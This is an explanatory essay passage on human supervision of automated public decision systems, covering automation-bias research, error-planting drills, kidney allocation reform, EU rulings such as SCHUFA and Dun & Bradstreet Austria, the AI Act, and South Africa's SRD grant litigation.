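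People and software often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a decision is right than it would be if their errors were independent. People may also stick to their first judgement, as the Douglas County teams generally did. If a colleague settled disagreements between the first person and the software, that could keep the first person from simply defending her own view.

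At £20 a case, first judgements on all 1,000 cases would cost an extra £20,000. Sampling 100 cases would cost £2,000 and could still show whether staff and software were disagreeing more over time. The office would have to choose the 100 at random, because staff who choose their own will tend to pick easy ones.

### Giving the work back

An employer can also return the whole task to people from time to time, instead of adding a step to each case. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Much like in the 1993 experiment, an automated routine monitored the engines during three half-hour sessions. In the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at noticing the routine's failures.

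In the middle of the second session, the researchers made one group monitor the engines without automation for ten minutes, a ninth of the total time. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring badly had to do this. Other participants kept the automation throughout. After the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more of its failures. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the benefit would last.

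*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites several other studies in which sharing tasks flexibly between people and machines preserved skills that heavy automation was eroding. Caseworkers use different skills from pilots or naval crews, but the method is easy to copy. A caseworker who handles 1,000 cases a year could decide 110 of them without the software, which would take up about the same share of her time as in the experiment.

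That practice might harm applicants. If she is right in 80% of cases and the software in 90%, those 110 people would receive about 11 more wrong decisions. The office can reduce this harm by running the software afterwards and reviewing any disagreement before sending out a decision.

Returning the task only to people who monitor badly takes less time, but an employer first has to find out who they are. Airports can test screeners with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, and the supervisor learns whether the screener noticed. An office could similarly test its caseworkers by planting errors, for instance by removing a medical certificate from the software's summary while leaving it in the file.

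An office needs to plant a fair number of errors to estimate how often a caseworker catches them. If she catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. Twenty planted errors might be enough to identify someone who has stopped checking, but not to rank colleagues who are all doing reasonably well. The office also has to remove every planted error before it affects an applicant.

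Planted errors could make people more alert, since participants in the 1993 experiment noticed more failures when the routine's reliability varied. They could also make people distrust good advice. If the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, catching 60% of them instead of 40% prevents ten wrong decisions. But if staff also overturn an extra 1% of the 950 correct recommendations, they add nearly ten wrong decisions. An office should therefore also plant unusual but correct recommendations and count how many of them staff reject.

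Managers can plant only the errors they have thought of, so staff could catch every missing certificate and still approve a rule that treats cancer as a sign of longer life.

A drill, in which staff do the work with the software switched off, can reveal gaps that nobody anticipated. AccComp discovered the gaps in its depreciation records only after it had dropped the software. If its accountants had prepared a few clients' reports by hand while FAMSyst was still running, they could have compared the two versions and found the missing figures straight away. This would have taken some days, and managers who saw no problem would have found it hard to justify repeating work that the software already did well.

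A useful drill has to be realistic. A housing office can practise slowly with copies of old applications, but a transplant service would need to practise at the speed of a real offer, using records of past donors. The drill should also include whoever would be on duty if the software failed, because otherwise it may show only that the most experienced person can still do the job.

### A decade of argument over kidneys

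The measures so far help people check a system that somebody else has designed, but patients and doctors can also help design one. *Voices in the Code*, a Russell Sage Foundation book by the researcher David Robinson, describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked out the rules of the US Kidney Allocation System together between 2004 and 2014. The system offers donated kidneys to patients on the national waiting list.

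The national transplant network combined this consultation with detailed forecasts. Analysts modelled what different rules would do, and transplant professionals added what they knew from practice. People without statistical training could then say which of the predicted consequences they valued, and over the years the participants built up a shared understanding of the system. The UK also had forecasts for its liver scheme, and a patient group warned early on about age, but the five-year cap stayed. Consultation can reveal a problem, but the problem gets fixed only if the designers are willing to change the rule.

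The old kidney algorithm remained in use until 4 December 2014, after more than a decade of debate and planning, according to Data & Society, a research institute that hosted a talk by Robinson. If the new rules were better, each year of discussion harmed patients on the list. That harm has to be weighed against the harm a faulty rule can do, as the liver scheme did to cancer patients. Public involvement did not cause all of the delay, because the modelling also took time.

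Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) calls public input and transparency key to the overhaul of kidney allocation. But this is one case, and Robinson chose it partly because there were few others to study. Transplant patients have strong reasons to take part, and they have organised charities and doctors who know them well. People applying for a rent supplement may have none of these, and few could keep attending meetings for ten years. An agency would probably have to pay advocates to represent them and set a deadline for its decision.

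### Knowing without being able to act

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and the media, object that disclosure changes little when the people who receive it have no power to act. For example, the liver calculator showed Sarah Meredith that her age counted against her but gave her no way to appeal. Knowing this may even have made her wait harder to bear.

The objection is strongest for individuals. Publicity gave patients and researchers some influence that the scheme's rules had not, and NHSBT eventually held a review that recommended an appeals process and a new score. But the patient group had first warned about the age problem ten years earlier, and agreeing on recommendations did not change who got a liver.

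An agency that publishes an audit or a calculator can shorten that delay by deciding beforehand what will happen if someone finds a fault. It could name the official who must reply, set a deadline, and say who may suspend the system in the meantime. It would also have to reopen the cases of applicants who have already lost out. In Arkansas, a single successful appeal might have ended the mistake if it had forced the state to recheck everyone with the same diagnosis.

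## What does the law require people to be told, and who must supervise?

An agency that publishes neither a calculator nor an audit may still have a legal duty to explain its decisions. In the European Union, data protection law determines what the agency must tell applicants, and the newer AI Act will require human supervision of many of the systems that affect them. American and South African courts have instead asked whether a person had a fair chance to show that a decision was wrong.

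### When a computer decides alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right can apply to a simple points formula as well as to a predictive model. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it.

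Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. A welfare agency will more often rely on a law that authorises the automation. The GDPR requires such a law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people but doesn't list them. Someone who loses a benefit may therefore depend more on her country's legislation for protection than someone who is refused a loan does.

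The GDPR also requires an organisation that makes these decisions to tell people so, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. It must do this when it obtains their data, and again if they ask.

The word "solely" could leave a gap in the law. Suppose a credit agency gives a customer a low score and a bank refuses her a loan because of it. The bank can say an employee made the decision, and the agency can say it only calculated a number, so neither would owe her an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end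 a contract with the person.

By the same reasoning, the Polish profiles that clerks could hardly change would probably count as decisions, while a score that a Douglas County team opened after making up its mind probably would not. SCHUFA concerned contracts, so a court would first have to extend it to public services. An applicant will find it hard to argue that her score counted as a decision, because she can't see how officials use it. The agency can point to its overrides, although an override rate is weak evidence of how carefully anyone looked.

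Awkwardly, the test also gives applicants a weaker claim to an explanation of a score under these rules when officials review it more seriously, even if the score was wrong and influenced the officials.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her too great a risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her, among other things, that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent showed that she had very good credit, the opposite of what the phone company had been told.

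The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic, and in October 2019 a federal court agreed that the company had broken the law. Vienna's city council was responsible for enforcing that decision but declined because, in its view, the company had already told CK enough, though the company had added nothing since the court ruled against it.

CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what information she would need. He said she would need her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. So that she could check that this information was true, he wanted the company to add a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

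The Court of Justice took a different view, holding that CK had a right to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form short and clear enough for her to understand and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard. The court accepted that a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person how different data would have changed her result, might be enough.

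Suppose EU law governed the rent supplement that Nadia missed by two points. The table compares three letters the agency might send her.

| What the letter contains | Would it probably be enough? |
|---|---|
| "We considered your income, savings and children equally" | No, because she can't tell why she was refused |
| The program's code and a record of every operation | No, because she couldn't follow it |
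| The figures the agency used, her 38 points, the 40 she needed, and two changes that would have been enough | Yes, if the figures are the ones the software used |

CK's difficulty was with the condition in the last row. She had good reason to think that her letter was false, and a clear explanation would not rule that out. The expert's list would have let a specialist check the company's account, while the court's standard is meant to let CK understand it. She needed to understand the account and have it checked, but the material for the check included other people's data and, according to Dun & Bradstreet, trade secrets.

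A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret can't settle that conflict by itself. It must inform an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). An official can then check the formula without CK seeing it. Austrian law had generally denied people access if it would endanger a trade secret. The legal commentary *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* (datenschutz notizen) describes that provision as illegal under EU law after the ruling.

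The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the explanation's purpose as enabling the person to understand and challenge the decision. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. By the time of the release, more than five years had passed since she won her case in the federal court, and the dispute still had to go back to Vienna.

### What the AI Act adds

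The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the word "solely" excludes. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and AI that assigns people to schools. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The provider must give the deployer instructions that explain what the system is for, how accurate it is and when it is likely to go wrong. The provider must also design the system so that a person can supervise it, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is being used.

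The Act names automation bias and requires a design that enables supervisors to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since explaining errors of over-reliance to the students in Skitka's flight simulator only partly helped. A provider could comply with this part of the Act by putting a warning on the screen, which officials would soon stop noticing.

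The Act also gives a person the right to an explanation if a decision seriously affects her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She has this right even if an official made the final decision. If a caseworker refused Nadia after reading a risk score, Nadia could ask how the score had affected the refusal. The caseworker may not know, since people are poor judges of what influenced them.

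Some allocation systems fall outside the Act because it covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore probably does not cover the housing office's points formula or the procedure that assigned Seattle's pupils. The GDPR could still apply to both, because it depends on whether a computer processes personal data, however simple the program.

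A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The delay gives companies and agencies more time to prepare, but until then applicants have less protection from systems already in use.

A separate EU law, the Platform Work Directive, covers the apps that allocate deliveries and taxi rides. A platform must tell its workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review.

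The directive also protects the people who supervise the software. They must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This should reduce the fear of blame that can make officials accept the software's output. But a directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, so the protection workers and supervisors get depends on what each country enacts.

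### Who may read the code?

While CK asked about her own score, the Spanish foundation Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, the program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio had found that BOSCO was refusing people who seemed entitled to the discount. The government would not release the code, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in Civio's favour.

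The Spanish ruling is compatible with the one from Luxembourg, where the Court of Justice held that a complex formula is no explanation, because the two courts were dealing with different readers. Code is useless to a pensioner who wants to know why she must pay the full price for electricity, but a programmer at Civio could use it to find a mistake that affects every pensioner with the same kind of income. A legal right to a personal explanation therefore can't replace a right for outsiders to inspect the system, and few pensioners would benefit from the second right without an organisation like Civio to use it.

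### The chance to answer

American law starts with the right to a hearing rather than with rules about software. The Constitution forbids a state to take away a person's property without "due process of law", and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments. Officials in New York had stopped people's payments before giving them a full hearing. The court held that the hearing had to come first, because someone with no other income may be unable to live while she waits to prove the officials wrong.

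The decision also described what a fair hearing requires. The agency must tell the recipient its reasons in time for her to prepare. She must be able to appear in person, present evidence and question witnesses against her. An impartial official must then decide based on the law and the evidence presented at the hearing, and give reasons.

A recipient cannot cross-examine a program, so if the main evidence against her is a score, her right to question it depends on someone at the hearing who understands the score. Tammy Dobbs's assessor in Arkansas could only report what the computer showed, and so could not have answered such questions. *Goldberg* also concerned people already receiving a benefit, so someone whose first application fails has a weaker claim to its protections.

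Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court held that the government could stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed what the recipient could lose, the risk of a mistake, how much more procedure would reduce that risk, and what that procedure would cost the government. This test resembles the rule for deciding when a caseworker should check a recommendation, though a busy supervisor may leave out the harm to the recipient, which the court counts. Both require an error rate, but a court may not have a reliable one for an opaque system, and the agency that could measure it has little reason to do so before somebody sues.

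### South Africa's grant for people without an income

A person can understand exactly why a computer refused her and still be unable to do anything about it. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is an example. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It paid R350 a month, and later R370, about $23.

According to the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), rules from April 2022 required people to apply online. The social security agency then ran two automated checks on each applicant. It searched government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asked the applicant's bank how much money had come into the account that month. If that total was above the income limit, which became R624 after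 an earlier lawsuit, the agency refused the application. If the two checks disagreed, the agency used the bank's figure.

The bank check counted every deposit as income, whatever it was for. Suppose Thandi has no income, and her brother sends her R700 for their mother's medicine. The system refuses her that month's grant because of the deposit. If she passes the money to a cousin who lives nearer the pharmacy, the system may refuse the cousin too, although neither of them is any richer.

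Both could easily understand the reason, which was that their deposits exceeded R624. Knowing this didn't help them, because the rules barred new evidence on appeal. Thandi could not show a message from her brother or a receipt from the pharmacy. The government conceded in court that such appeals were too narrow.

In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the government on most points. He held that income meant money received regularly from work or investments, and that financial support meant support a person had a right to, so an occasional gift was neither. The bank check therefore measured the wrong thing. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, and he called it absurd to expect poor applicants to correct the government's records. He also found it irrational to accept only online applications for a grant meant for people who often had no smartphone.

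He did, however, allow the online form to keep asking applicants how much money they had received in the past month, including gifts. The campaigners wanted him to strike the question out, but he let it stand because the agency could legitimately collect the information as long as it did not count every gift as income.

The National Treasury defended the checks on grounds of cost and fraud. It said that no other method could establish people's income so reliably for a grant of this size, and that a narrower definition of "income" would cost tens of billions of rand more a year. The judge accepted that the risk of abuse was large. But the government had budgeted for 10.5 million people while estimating that more than 18.3 million qualified. He concluded that the barriers were partly meant to keep the numbers down, which the government disputes.

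According to the judgment, approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the stricter rules arrived. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million. About 69% of applications were approved in both months, so an audit that looked only at the refusal rate would have found no change. These figures can't isolate the effect of online-only applications or of the bank check, because the income limit also dropped that April, from R595 to R350.

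The campaigners told the court that the databases wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. University researchers inferred this estimate from the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people changed jobs, not from a count of actual mistakes. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the appeal the campaigners cited a database error rate of 33% and said that the agency had rejected 99% of internal appeals. Such a high rejection rate would be likely even if many of the first decisions were wrong, because an appeal that can consider only the original information will tend to produce the original answer.

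The High Court ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit in line with the cost of living and increase the grant over time. The Department of Social Development said in *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement* that it disagreed and would appeal. Judge Twala, who had made the order, gave permission to appeal because he thought the case complex and serious enough for a higher court (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*).

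The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not given judgment three months later. About 8 million people were receiving the grant. The government had extended it until March 2028, but the Treasury had insisted that a permanent basic income policy wait for the ruling.

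The appeal may settle more than the meaning of income, because the judges admitted a research organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, to advise them on automated decisions. The organisation argues in Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) that such systems can discriminate if they lack safeguards. One of its directors, Mark Gaffley, accepts in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but he wants governments to monitor them. The High Court's ruling fits that view. The judge did not need the source code to condemn what the bank check counted and the recourse applicants had.

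### Can a human supervisor do what the law expects?

Much of the law in this area relies on a person to watch the software and step in. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind. He found that they assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. He argues that they also make it easier to adopt flawed software, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the official who supervises it.

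If Green is right, a supervisor can leave applicants worse off than no supervisor would. Suppose a program is wrong in 10% of cases. Without human review, a minister would reject it and either keep the old procedure or demand a better program, but she agrees to buy it when she hears that caseworkers will review every decision. If the caseworkers catch a fifth of the errors, 8% of decisions are still wrong, and the agency can now blame the caseworkers for them.

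Green proposes moving the burden from the supervisor to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its staff can supervise it as proposed. The public could then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would take longer than appointing a supervisor. It would also have raised a useful question for the South African government before April 2022 about how an official was supposed to notice that a deposit was for medicine.

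The best reply to Green accepts most of his evidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, agrees in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not by itself make decisions better, and that agencies should not use one to deflect responsibility. But it treats the failures as the result of bad working conditions that employers can change. Drawing on earlier research, it sets out four conditions for effective oversight:

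- The supervisor has a practical way to intervene and override the system.
- She has the information she needs to understand and assess its decisions.
- She has real freedom to disagree.
- She intends to protect the people the decisions affect.

Several public systems have failed to meet these conditions. In Poland, some local managers discouraged or prohibited job centre staff from changing a profile because they feared attention from higher authorities. When an algorithm adjusted British pupils' exam grades in 2020, about 40% of them got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

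Australia's Robodebt scheme did not meet the last condition. From 2016 to 2019 it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent them debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many approved them without a proper review because managers set targets for the number of notices rather than their accuracy. More training in how the software worked would not have fixed this problem.

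The condition about intentions is also the hardest to meet by law. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, giving some of them recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others recommendations from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Even if a law requires an employer to appoint a competent supervisor with the power to say no, it can't easily make her want to use that power against the employer.

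Better explanations don't remove the problem either. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. An explanation short and clear enough to satisfy an applicant under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* may therefore be a poor one for the official who has to catch the system's errors.

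The paper also makes more practical proposals. Employers should give supervisors enough time and protect them from punishment for overruling the software. The software should pass a case to a person when records conflict, for example when someone's declared income does not match the official figure. South Africa's rules instead let the bank's figure settle the matter. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, though the paper does not interpret the law and is not binding.

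The EDPS shows why supervision often fails, but it does not show that supervision works once an employer has met all four conditions. The screeners in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, which suggests that supervision can sometimes work. However, they had information the software lacked, and nobody has tested the four conditions together over several years in a benefits office.

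Green and the EDPS disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An agency could use the four conditions as part of the justification Green demands. To do so, it would test its supervisors with planted errors before relying on them and publish how many they catch. If they catch few, the agency should improve the software or the conditions, or keep the old procedure. The AI Act requires supervisors to be competent but doesn't specify how many errors they must be able to find.
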